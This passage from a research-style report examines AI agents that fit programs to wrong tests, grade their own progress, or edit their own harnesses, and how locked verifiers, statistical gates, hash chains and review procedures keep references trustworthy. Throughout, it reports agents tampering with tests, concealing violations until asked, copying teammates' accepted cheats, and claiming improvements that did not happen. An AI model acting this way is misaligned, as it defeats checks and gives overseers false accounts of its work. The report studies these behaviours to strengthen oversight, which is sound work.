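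Sonnet also judged the records. It identified all 55 violations but also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. In three of those five, a test in the supposedly sound version contradicted the specification, and the agent had fitted its program to that test. Agents can therefore fit programs to faulty tests even when nobody has planted them.

Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the longer repair tasks. Some monitors accepted an agent's claim that it had followed the wrong test to keep the program compatible with older versions. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented this reason or misunderstood the task.

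Hidden tests help with detection only where they differ from the visible ones. A hidden test that repeated the visible test's error would not expose a program fitted to that error. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and that adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

### How often current agents cheat

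The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and averages the rates over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

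Small differences in this ranking may be due to chance, as the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker's definition of cheating also covers more than changes to reference data. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. The overall rates therefore do not measure how often an agent would edit a test or fit its code to one.

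Rule-breaking can be much more common on impossible tasks, even among recent models. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 broke the rules in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks, though it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked earlier about hypothetical dilemmas. A model's answers about what it would do may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour when a test is wrong.

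Instructions and examples also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after reading that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Agents that read a shared log of past submissions can therefore treat it as a second, informal standard, and locking the tests does not correct the log.

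Reports from everyday use are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints from public posts. An automated classifier labelled 45 of the 3,607 complaints (1.2%) as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection leaves out the many sessions where nothing went wrong, so the 1.2% does not measure how often agents tamper with tests.

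### A way to report a wrong test

If an agent finds a wrong test that it cannot edit, it can fit its program to the test, submit a correct program that fails it, or tell someone the test is wrong. Many test set-ups don't support the third option because they accept only a finished program.

Zhong and colleagues let agents on the repair tasks flag an error for human review, which ended the task immediately. On tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's violation rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly, so the option led agents to abandon few tasks they could have solved.

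The agents' standard instructions already told them to stop and explain if a test was faulty. But after a failed submission, the software sent back the test results and made them continue for a fixed number of turns, so explaining the fault did not end the task. This may be why adding an option that did end it helped so much.

On the simpler puzzles, stricter wording alone greatly reduced violations for some models. With contradictory tests, a strict instruction to stop and explain reduced the violation rate from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from more than 85% to 33% for o3. On the repair tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

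Ghosh saw a similar pattern in a pilot study of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks with contradictory tests. When the instructions did not forbid test edits, the model edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and reported the edit each time. An automatic rule that checked only for edits would have classed these runs as false claims of success. When the instructions forbade edits and asked the model to say if the tests could not all pass, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without that request, it declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, although it still disclosed the conflict. The samples are small, and in half of the last 12 runs the model was also under more pressure to finish.

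Asking for a report at the end is useful too. In Ghosh's main study, the agents admitted all 55 violations when asked to tell the user what they had changed and why. Before that question, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, only 72 of 264 violations (27%) came with a clear explanation of the conflict. A statement that all tests pass is literally true after a violation, so a user who wants to know about wrong tests should ask about them directly. However, the report comes after the agent has already written the faulty program.

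It is better for the agent to propose a correction that someone else can review. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 5.5 was responsible for a puzzle app's answer checker and its tests. The model found a test that contradicted the specification, declined to change the program to pass it, and suggested changing the one wrong value if the person in charge of the release agreed. The case still counted as a failure under the benchmark's scoring rule.

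The reviewer needs to know what the program is supposed to do. In ImpossibleBench, the specification is correct by design, so an agent that follows it is correct. In an ordinary project, the specification may be out of date and the test correct, or the agent may have misread both, as with the test that expected 1961. The agent should therefore report the conflict and its evidence, and the test should stay unchanged until someone has checked the intended behaviour with a source other than the agent.

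## Long-running agents that grade their own progress

A coding agent can check its program against a test, but an agent that works for weeks towards an open-ended goal, such as increasing sign-ups for a service, often has no equally clear check and may have to judge for itself whether each change helped. Each version it accepts becomes the baseline for the next, so its judgments affect its reference data.

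In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) describe a web service where an agent graded its own progress for about six weeks. The agent counted a round of work as a success if it produced a new analysis, and all 57 rounds it evaluated passed. Over the same period, visits, signups and payments were flat or zero. One case can't establish a cause, so they ran an experiment.

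### One agent, three evaluators

Park and Choi asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors signed up. The visitors were simulated, and a program set their chance of signing up based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear signup prompt, the size of the page, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. The program reused the same random numbers within a run, so chance could not make a good change look bad. The agent had no access to this program, which Park and Choi confirmed at the start of every run.

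Each run had six rounds. In each round the agent proposed a change, an evaluator accepted or rejected it, and the software undid rejected changes. The agent stayed the same throughout, but the evaluator was one of three:

- The agent itself, whose change passed if it had edited the files and given a reason.
- A stronger language model, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the differences from the current version and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject changes by default, and they warned that decorative additions could reduce signups.
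- An outside evaluator, which accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Three runs per evaluator gave 54 rounds. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The website started with about 33 signups. The next table gives averages for each evaluator.

| Evaluator | Share of accepted changes that brought no improvement | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end |
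|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside evaluator | 0% | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

When the agent graded itself, signups fell 19% from their peak. In one run, it raised signups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing steps and adding a clear prompt. It then added a testimonial and other standard marketing touches, and signups fell to 91, but the agent reported six improvements in a row.

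The outside evaluator's 0% and the fact that its runs ended at their best point both follow from its rule. The stronger model's results are more informative. Its percentages correspond to accepting 4 of 10 unhelpful changes and 5 of 8 helpful ones. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model could tell helpful changes from unhelpful ones.

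The model had sensible reasons for its decisions, including its decision to accept a restyled page with a list of benefits. That change lost 23 signups. The model could work out from the files how large the page had become, but nothing it read showed how much page size mattered to these visitors.

One objection is that Park and Choi wrote the rules for the visitors, including the rule that made decorative additions harmful. They accept that the size of the gap depends on those rules, but cite research on controlled web experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible did nothing or did harm. They also changed their definition of failure. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes that had exactly no effect. By that definition, all three evaluators score 0%, because every unhelpful change that the first two accepted reduced signups.

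The outside evaluator could also be wrong about what matters. When the agent removed an email verification step, signups rose by 7, but the stronger model objected that the extra signups would be unverified, and many businesses would agree.

### When the work itself holds the answer

Park and Choi then gave the same agent a task with a visible specification. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. Anyone could check all five requirements by reading the files, without any visitors to the site.

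The stronger model now accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected every change that did not, so its figure fell from 44% to 0%. This fits Gabor and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that a language-model judge works well on clear cases. Self-grading still did badly, and half of the changes the agent accepted brought no improvement. The agent could have checked the specification, but its acceptance rule did not require it to.

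Another variation tested whether the outside evaluator helped by accepting the right changes or by giving the agent useful figures. When it reported only "accepted" or "rejected", the runs ended at an average of 110 signups, compared with 113 when it also reported the figures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the decisions to accept or reject changes, although each average covers only three runs.

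Park and Choi call the experiment a pilot. It used one agent model and one open-ended task. They recommend append-only logs because an agent that can overwrite its records can describe old failures as progress, but they did not test this separately. In the run that ended at 91 signups, an append-only log would have preserved six claims of improvement, three of which were false.

### A gate that allows repeated checks

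The simulated visitors responded at once and without random variation. Real signups vary from week to week, so a gate that accepted a change whenever signups rose would sometimes accept one when the rise was due to chance.

The same problem arises when agents edit themselves. An agent's harness is the software around its language model, including its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyses public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that revises its own harness after reading the record of a failed task. A typical revision fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. A net gain of one task is hard to distinguish from luck, which makes it tempting to keep testing until the answer looks clear.

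Repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose an edit makes no difference, and each day the agent tries it on a new batch of tasks, using a test with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive within ten days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each day's test instead pooled all the batches so far, the chance would be lower but still well above 5%.

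The gates in the self-editing system described by Sengupta use statistics that remain valid however often the agent checks them. They work like a bet against the claim that the edit is useless:

1. Start with 1 unit of money.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same task, and ignore the task if both succeed or both fail.
3. Otherwise, stake half the money on the new version. Multiply the money by 1.5 if the new version succeeded and by 0.5 if the old one did.
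4. Accept the edit if the money ever reaches 20.

If the edit makes no difference, a win and a loss are equally likely, so each bet leaves the money unchanged on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is then at most 5%. This limit holds even if the agent checks the total after every task and stops at any point. Eight straight wins would be enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With two losses, the new version would need 11 wins.

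In the analysis by He, a bet of this type tested whether a revision was more likely to fix the failure that had prompted it than the agent's other failures. Of 145 revisions, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The bet ended with 0.15 left, far below the 20 needed.

An agent that tests many edits needs another safeguard, because each test is another chance to accept a useless edit. If that chance is 5% per test, 20 useless edits have a 64% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. Sengupta therefore sets a limit on the overall chance of a false acceptance and gives each new test a smaller share of it, so the shares never add up to more than the limit, however many edits the agent proposes. With a 5% limit, the first test gets about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. In the betting example, these edits would have to reach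 about 33, 164 and 3,900 units, or 9, 13 and 21 straight wins.

The drawback of this protection is that good edits late in the sequence need far more evidence than early ones. Sengupta acknowledges that such a gate guarantees safety but not progress, and may reject edits indefinitely. It is also an open question whether the guarantee holds when the agent chooses the edits and each edit changes the data that follow. Sengupta's gate for harness edits subtracts a penalty for that change in the data, using the same sensitivity measure as the convergence condition for retrained predictors.

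The bet protects against luck but not against faulty tests. If the tests that decide each task contain the agent's own mistake, a new version can win every bet by repeating it.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

Sengupta's system limits this risk by separating the tests that guide the agent from the tests that grade it. When the agent has a bug to fix, a language model reads the bug report and writes small tests for the correct behaviour. The system keeps only the tests that fail on the unrepaired program. As the agent works, it sees how many of these tests its repair now passes.

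The project's real tests serve as a held-out grader. They run once, on the finished repair, so they measure the result without guiding the work.

Suppose a program wrongly returns 28 for the number of days in February 2000. The system keeps a self-written test that expects 29 because the program fails it, and drops one that expects 28 because the program passes it. But the program would fail a test that expects 30 too, so this rule alone would keep that wrong test. A language model also compares each failure with the reported symptom, which may catch some of these errors. Because the tests can be wrong, Sengupta calls a repair that passes them "promising" and relies on the held-out grader to judge it.

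Sengupta tried the system on 52 real bug reports, mostly from two Python projects. With all the self-editing and search methods turned off, GLM 5.2 solved 24 and GPT-5.5 solved 29. With most of those methods turned on, they solved 28 and 34. Each figure comes from a single run.

Gains of this size could be luck. Across all the configurations tested with GPT-5.5, 17 bugs were always solved and 10 never were. If each of the other 25 were a coin flip, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 bugs. When the gate for harness edits was run on its own, it accepted no edits, so the agent was unchanged, yet it solved 36 bugs, 7 more than the control.

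The gains of 4 and 5 also don't test that gate, because Sengupta had turned it off in those runs to save time. A simpler gate in the same system shows more clearly what checking can do. Many of the agent's proposed edits could not be applied to the code, mainly because they referred to code that an earlier repair had already replaced. The failures had seemed to come from plus and minus signs that the agent had copied from a listing of changes, so the system tried removing the signs from 34 failed edits. Because none of the edits worked afterward, the gate rejected the fix.

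Self-written checks can also miss failures that happen after the agent has finished. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five simulated tasks, such as playing arcade games and compiling a daily report, along with checks on the programs' assumptions. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by delaying some of the information a program received, and counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance.

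In four of the five tasks, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. In the fifth, they caught all eight failures. For three of the tasks, a simple rule that raised an alarm when the success count halved missed 7% to 9%. Across three tasks, once someone called the agent back, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm, without being told what had changed.

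During development, the system kept a new version of a program only if it did the task better, so nothing rewarded good checks. When Codex learned that only a failed check would call it back, the misses fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to 0% for the daily report. Three openly available models still missed 84% to 100%. A large part of the problem was that the checks covered too little. Adding 32 checks on relations in the program's records, even ones picked at random, removed most of the misses.

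### A verifier the agent can read but not change

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite almost all of a coding agent's harness, including its instructions, tools, memory and control software. The agent could make changes only inside one folder. The verifier that scored the tasks, the records of past runs and the language model's settings were read-only. As with the locked scorers in the previous section, the agent therefore could not raise its score by changing how it was calculated.

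For each edit, the agent also had to record the evidence, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The system checked these predictions against the next round of results and reversed edits that had not worked. This log is reference data that the agent writes about itself, but the verifier's results determine whether the entries were right.

Over ten rounds, the success rate on 89 command-line tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The agent correctly predicted 51% of the tasks that went from failing to passing, about five times the rate for random guesses, but only 11% of those that went from passing to failing, about twice the random rate. An agent reviewing its own edits would therefore have approved many that broke something. The system found the new failures because it reran every task, including those the agent expected to be unaffected.

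### Evaluation that corrects its own rules

Making a verifier read-only preserves its faults as well as its strengths. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) describes an evaluation that changed its own rules and became more accurate in several respects. The evaluation covered SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent, using 8,537 exchanges with 1,136 real users.

The evaluators are separate from SharpInsight. They first collect simple facts from the logs, such as whether a user repeated a request, and fixed rules then turn those facts into results. When an audit finds a fault, the system changes the rule, gives it a new version number and recalculates the results from the original logs. Ren and Ahn report seven corrections, including these four:

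| Fault | Correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators saw only about 6% of the text of long reports | Show them the full text | The score for the same 20 reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79 |
| 87% of matches for a Chinese word for "human" were really part of the term for "AI" | Match other phrases and exclude the lookalike | No matches remained |
| Users came back within a week more often after a failure (79%) than after a success (60%) | Leave out visits made to repeat the same request | The rates became 48% and 56% |
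| Two models disagreed about some kinds of misconduct | Drop those questions until someone redefines them | Conduct flags fell from 63 to 14 |

The first correction made SharpInsight look worse. On partial text, 90% of the long reports seemed free of contradictions, but on the full text, only 1 of the 20 was. An evaluator that was drifting into agreement with the agent would be unlikely to make this correction.

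The other corrections are less clear-cut. Ren and Ahn acknowledge that leaving out repeat requests removes the visits that are more common after failures, so part of the reversal comes from the new definition. Dropping questions the models disagree on may also hide real faults. One model flagged the agent for overclaiming 53 times and the other 15 times, and nobody established which was closer to the truth.

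The best-supported correction is to the gate that checks new versions of SharpInsight for declines in seven measures. To test it, Ren and Ahn randomly split the users into two equal groups 4,000 times. Both groups had used the same version, so any alarm was false. The original gate raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because it treated every exchange as independent even though a few heavy users could shift the averages. They rewrote the gate to account for this and set its alarm levels using half of the splits. On the other half, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%.

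Random splitting produced cases where the right answer was known in advance, which made it possible to measure the gate's errors without trusting the gate. The new version misses small declines. For an 80% chance of detection, the failure rate has to rise by 3.2 percentage points and the rate of repeated requests by 18.1 points.

Several features kept these corrections from becoming self-confirming. The original logs stayed available, users' behaviour provided evidence the evaluators had not written, and people set the requirements and reviewed the results. The evidence is still incomplete. The two models that checked each other both come from Anthropic and may make the same errors, and there is no set of human judgements to compare them with. SharpInsight had not yet received the fixes proposed in the evaluation.

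### How a fixed test wears out

A test can lose its value even if nobody alters it and the agent never sees the answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the agent learns only its total score. It starts with guesses, changes one answer at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. After at most 100 changes it scores 100% by matching every answer in the key, including any wrong ones, but it has learned nothing that would help with a new question.

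Picking the best of many versions also inflates the test score, though less than working through the answers one by one. If a team tries 1,000 versions that all guess at random, the best will score about 66% on the 100 questions and about 50% on new ones. A test with 10,000 questions would reduce the best score to about 52%. The one-at-a-time method would still work on the larger test, but it would need more attempts. Dwork and colleagues addressed this problem of repeated use in their 2015 work on the reusable holdout.

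Agents that rewrite their harnesses run into the same problem. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), cites a comparison in which unrestricted self-editing scored highest on the development tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks, while more than doubling the text the agent processed per task. The paper also describes searches that produced lookup tables, which passed every visible check and failed completely on new inputs.

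The system built by Lin and colleagues chose its best harness using the same 89 tasks on which they reported the rise to 77.0%. On 500 tasks from a different benchmark, the new harness used 12% less text and raised the success rate from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks. Three other language models gained between 5.1 and 10.1 percentage points from it, but these gains were measured on the original 89 tasks. They show that the harness was not tied to one model, though it may still have been fitted to those tasks.

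Selection can also make an agent's edits look better targeted than they are. A simulation by He of the Darwin Gödel Machine used edits whose true effects averaged zero and kept the resulting agents according to the system's own rules. In the median simulation the highest score reached 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run, so the rising score alone is no evidence that the agent learned from its failures. This differs from overfitting because some of the selected edits would be real improvements.

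Statistical gates don't fix a test that has been reused too often either. If every edit faces the same 52 tasks, a gate can establish that an edit helps on those tasks, but not that it will help on others. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping development and test tasks strictly apart, removing any overlap, and freezing the harness before the final test. The final score is a fair estimate only if nobody has used the test tasks to choose between versions. If a team changes the harness because of that score, it needs new tasks for the next final test.

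## How to keep a reference the agent cannot rewrite

Ren and Ahn could recalculate SharpInsight's results after each rule change because the original logs still existed. To get the same protection, an organisation has to stop the agent from altering the original data, detect changes by anyone else, and still have a way to fix mistakes.

### Permissions and write-once storage

The simplest control is to run the agent under an account that can read the reference data but not change it. Only a second account, whose password or key the agent doesn't have, can make edits. The permission checks should run on a different machine, because an agent that can run commands might find a key or change a setting on its own machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a system, in which the software running the agent holds neither the keys nor the access rules.

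An administrator can still change the data or give the agent write access by mistake. Write-once storage guards against this by allowing new files but blocking edits and deletions of existing ones until a set date, so any correction has to be a new file. The date should fall after the last time anyone will need the reference. If the administrator can lift the lock early, it protects the data only from the agent.

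### A chain of three records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changed data almost always gives a different one. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint depends on that record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint.

Suppose three records hold a phone network's normal call volume for three successive months. A toy hash function computes each record's fingerprint by adding its call volume to the previous record's fingerprint, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits. The first record uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

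| Record | Value | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 0 | (0 + 412) × 37 = 15,244 | 244 |
| 2 | 418 | 244 | (244 + 418) × 37 = 24,494 | 494 |
| 3 | 431 | 494 | (494 + 431) × 37 = 34,225 | 225 |

Someone later changes the second value from 418 to 468. How a checker discovers this depends on how much else the editor changes:

1. If the editor changes only the value, the checker calculates a fingerprint of 344 for record 2, but the stored one is 494.
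2. If the editor also replaces 494 with 344 in record 2, record 3 still lists 494 as the previous fingerprint.
3. If the editor rewrites record 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, but its last fingerprint is now 675. Anyone who kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 225, can see that something has changed.

The third case is why someone has to keep the latest fingerprint outside the system. *aiAuthZ* suggests write-once storage or a public append-only log. If the operator saves the fingerprint once an hour, an editor could still rewrite the entries made since the last save undetected.

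With the toy function, it is easy to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. For example, a value of 1,418 in record 2 also gives 494. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. In *aiAuthZ*, each fingerprint also covers a sequence number, so a check can distinguish a missing record from an altered one.

The chain can't show that the first entry was true. If the normal volume was 421 and the agent entered 412, every fingerprint would still be correct. The chain can't recover an overwritten value either, so the organisation also needs a protected copy of the records themselves.

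### Entries that never reach the log

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test from another study in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, likewise guarantees that recorded events stay intact but not that every event reaches the recorder. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the same organisation runs both the agent and its append-only log, people who rely on the log still have to trust that organisation.

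The phone network's equipment could keep an outside log by recording each configuration change itself, whether or not the agent reported it. The log would still be incomplete if the agent could make changes another way. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that a signed log supplied by the party under audit cannot prove that no violation happened, even though one authenticated action, together with a complete record of the agent's permissions, can prove that the agent broke a rule.

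### What the chain costs

Fingerprints add little time. In the developers' benchmark of *AuditWeave* (2026), a program that records AI-assisted work, adding an event to a hash chain took 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list. But the program recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds. A call to a language model typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so the chain would add well under 1% to the time of each call.

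The fingerprints also take up little space. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so storing two with each record adds about 64 megabytes per million records. Outside checkers do not need to download the whole log if the operator arranges the fingerprints in a tree. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

Keeping the contents costs more, and privacy law may require an organisation to delete some of them. In *aiAuthZ*, the fingerprint covers a digest of the contents instead of the contents, so the operator can erase personal data without breaking the chain. The chain records the erasure, but nobody can check afterwards whether the erased entry was true.

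### Correcting without overwriting

If the agent finds an error in a reference it can't edit, it needs a way to get the error fixed. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. The agent submits the current value, its proposed value and its evidence.
2. Software shows a reviewer the difference between the two.
3. The reviewer checks the evidence against a source other than the agent and approves or rejects the change.
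4. An approved change becomes a new record that points to the one it replaces, which stays in storage.
5. The reference gets a new version number, and later results state which version they used.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memories, covers the first three steps. The software stores a new memory, or merges or deletes old ones, only after a person has seen and approved the change. By default, memories can still expire without review, so a true record could disappear. In the published example, the agent's request contains the setting that requires approval, so an organisation using the format should enforce that setting outside the agent.

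Review delays good corrections as well as bad ones. *MoM* (2026), a memory design, avoids the delay by accepting each new value immediately and keeping the old one, with a record of where it came from and what it replaced. Someone can reverse a mistaken correction later, but the agent uses the wrong value until then. This may be acceptable for a customer's preferred delivery time but not for an answer key used to decide which model a company releases.

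Reversing a wrong correction may not remove the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. *MoM* links observations to the values derived from them, which could help a reviewer find those conclusions. *ChronoMem* (2026) instead restores the agent's whole memory to an earlier state, which removes later conclusions but also any sound notes written since.

Reviewer time may cost far more than the computing. If an agent proposed 200 changes a day and each took three minutes to check, review would take ten hours a day. Automatic approval is cheaper but needs a reliable test. *Nautilus Compass*, the monitor that compares prompts with stored examples, accepts a new set of examples only if AUROC rises by more than 0.005. It rejects the set if AUROC falls by more than 0.01 and marks anything in between as marginal. The test has 50 good and 50 bad prompts, which make 2,500 pairs, so a new set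 can pass by ranking just 13 more pairs correctly, which could easily be luck.

*Nautilus Compass* had also used mistakes on those 100 prompts to write better examples, which raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.923. On a separate set of prompts from real sessions, AUROC was 0.83. That set is frozen and carries a warning never to use it for tuning. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets, but 0.83 is the better guide to performance on new prompts.

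Two changes that each pass review can still cause problems when combined. Darbari and colleagues propose rerunning the checks on one change after the other has taken effect and measuring how much the result changes. They would also track the share of changes that completed every required check, with a target of 100%.

### Naming the version behind a score

In the first section's example, the classifier's score rose when an outside checker corrected some of the 100 labels, although the classifier had not changed. A reader who saw only the two scores would think the classifier had improved.

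Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found the same problem in public rankings of AI agents. One of them, τ²-bench, tests customer-service agents and lets users grade old conversations again with newer scoring code. Liu examined three such updates:

- **Banking.** The developers fixed the grading and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. The fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
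- **Airline.** An update changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, and the developers listed the changes without a warning. When Liu regraded 800 old conversations, 77 results flipped, some in each direction, and two models swapped places.
- **Telecoms.** The software misread the type of agent in four files and rebuilt the test without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program reported them without stopping.

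The banking update improved the reference but made old and new scores incomparable. Liu recommends that every score be labeled with the versions of the scoring code and task data, and that developers publish a task-by-task list of changes whenever they regrade. The regrading program should also stop if too many replayed steps give different results from the original run. The old scores should stay available, because without them the new scores in the telecoms case might have looked like real failures.

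### When the preserved record is wrong

Protecting a record from changes also preserves any mistakes already in it. Liu's other leaderboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), publishes archives of what each agent did. In its airline tests, an agent changes flight reservations in a simulated database. The grader finds the correct final state by running the reference solution in the same simulation, which records the agent's and the grader's actions in a single list. HAL then saved that list as the agent's actions, so the archives attribute the grader's actions to the agent.

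As a result, 68% of the 2,334 public airline records contained actions by the grader. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record listed the complete correct solution. Liu also replayed the stored actions from records whose reference solution had at least two substantive steps. The replay matched the recorded score in 70% of them, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. A model trained on the uncorrected archive would have learned partly from the grader's actions.

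Some of the scores were misleading too. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and HAL's general-purpose agent often finished in a way that did not trigger it. The grader scored only 51% of that agent's attempts, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the agent's accuracy on the relevant tasks rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent designed for this kind of test. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

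A hash chain over these archives would not have revealed the errors, because nobody altered the archives after HAL saved them. Liu found the errors by comparing the archives with lower-level logs of the agents' own tool calls. In that comparison, Liu first looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and missed 73 attempts where they were in the middle. Liu later posted a correction in the same public discussion.

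HAL's maintainers confirmed the faults and posted notes on the leaderboard 32 days after Liu's report. They left the archives unchanged, so people who had already downloaded them would not see the notes. Liu proposes that each dataset include a machine-readable correction file listing the known errors, the affected records and the rule for fixing them. Each recorded action should also have a tag showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it. Liu's evidence comes from only two leaderboards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but many other benchmarks grade and store results in similar ways.

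### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops and logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and some used in regulated products such as medical devices. Many coding and research agents would not be classed as high-risk.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The article does not prescribe particular measures, such as a frozen reference or a human reviewer.

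Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read this duty as applying to models that keep updating their parameters. They add that feedback loops in other high-risk systems may still fall under Article 15's general accuracy requirement. It is less clear how the duty applies to an agent that has a fixed model but writes its own notes. Its outputs become later inputs, but Article 15 does not specify whether keeping notes counts as learning.

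Article 15 also makes a distinction similar to the one between correction and tampering. Nolte and colleagues explain that its robustness rules cover unintentional faults and its cybersecurity rules cover deliberate attacks. The cybersecurity rules refer to unauthorised third parties, so an agent's good-faith edits would fall under the robustness rules.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the log must also name the reference database used for each check. Article 12 does not require this of other systems, nor does it require hash chains or write-once storage. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide goes further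 and recommends giving every set of training and reference data a unique identifier.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, and the appliedAI Institute describes the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Keeping logs for only six months may not be enough to investigate slow drift. If a company compares an agent with a baseline it froze a year ago, the logs that show how that baseline arose may already be gone.

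Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that two more detailed technical standards, an international one on AI logging and a related European one, were in late drafts but not final. VDE, a German technical association, says the European draft is intended for harmonisation under the Act. Once it is harmonised, authorities will presume that a company following the standard complies with the rules it covers.

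None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them without changing the wording of the articles on feedback loops and logs. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

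The same regulation allows organisations, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This could let them check for a harmful loop, but the regulation does not require them to.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
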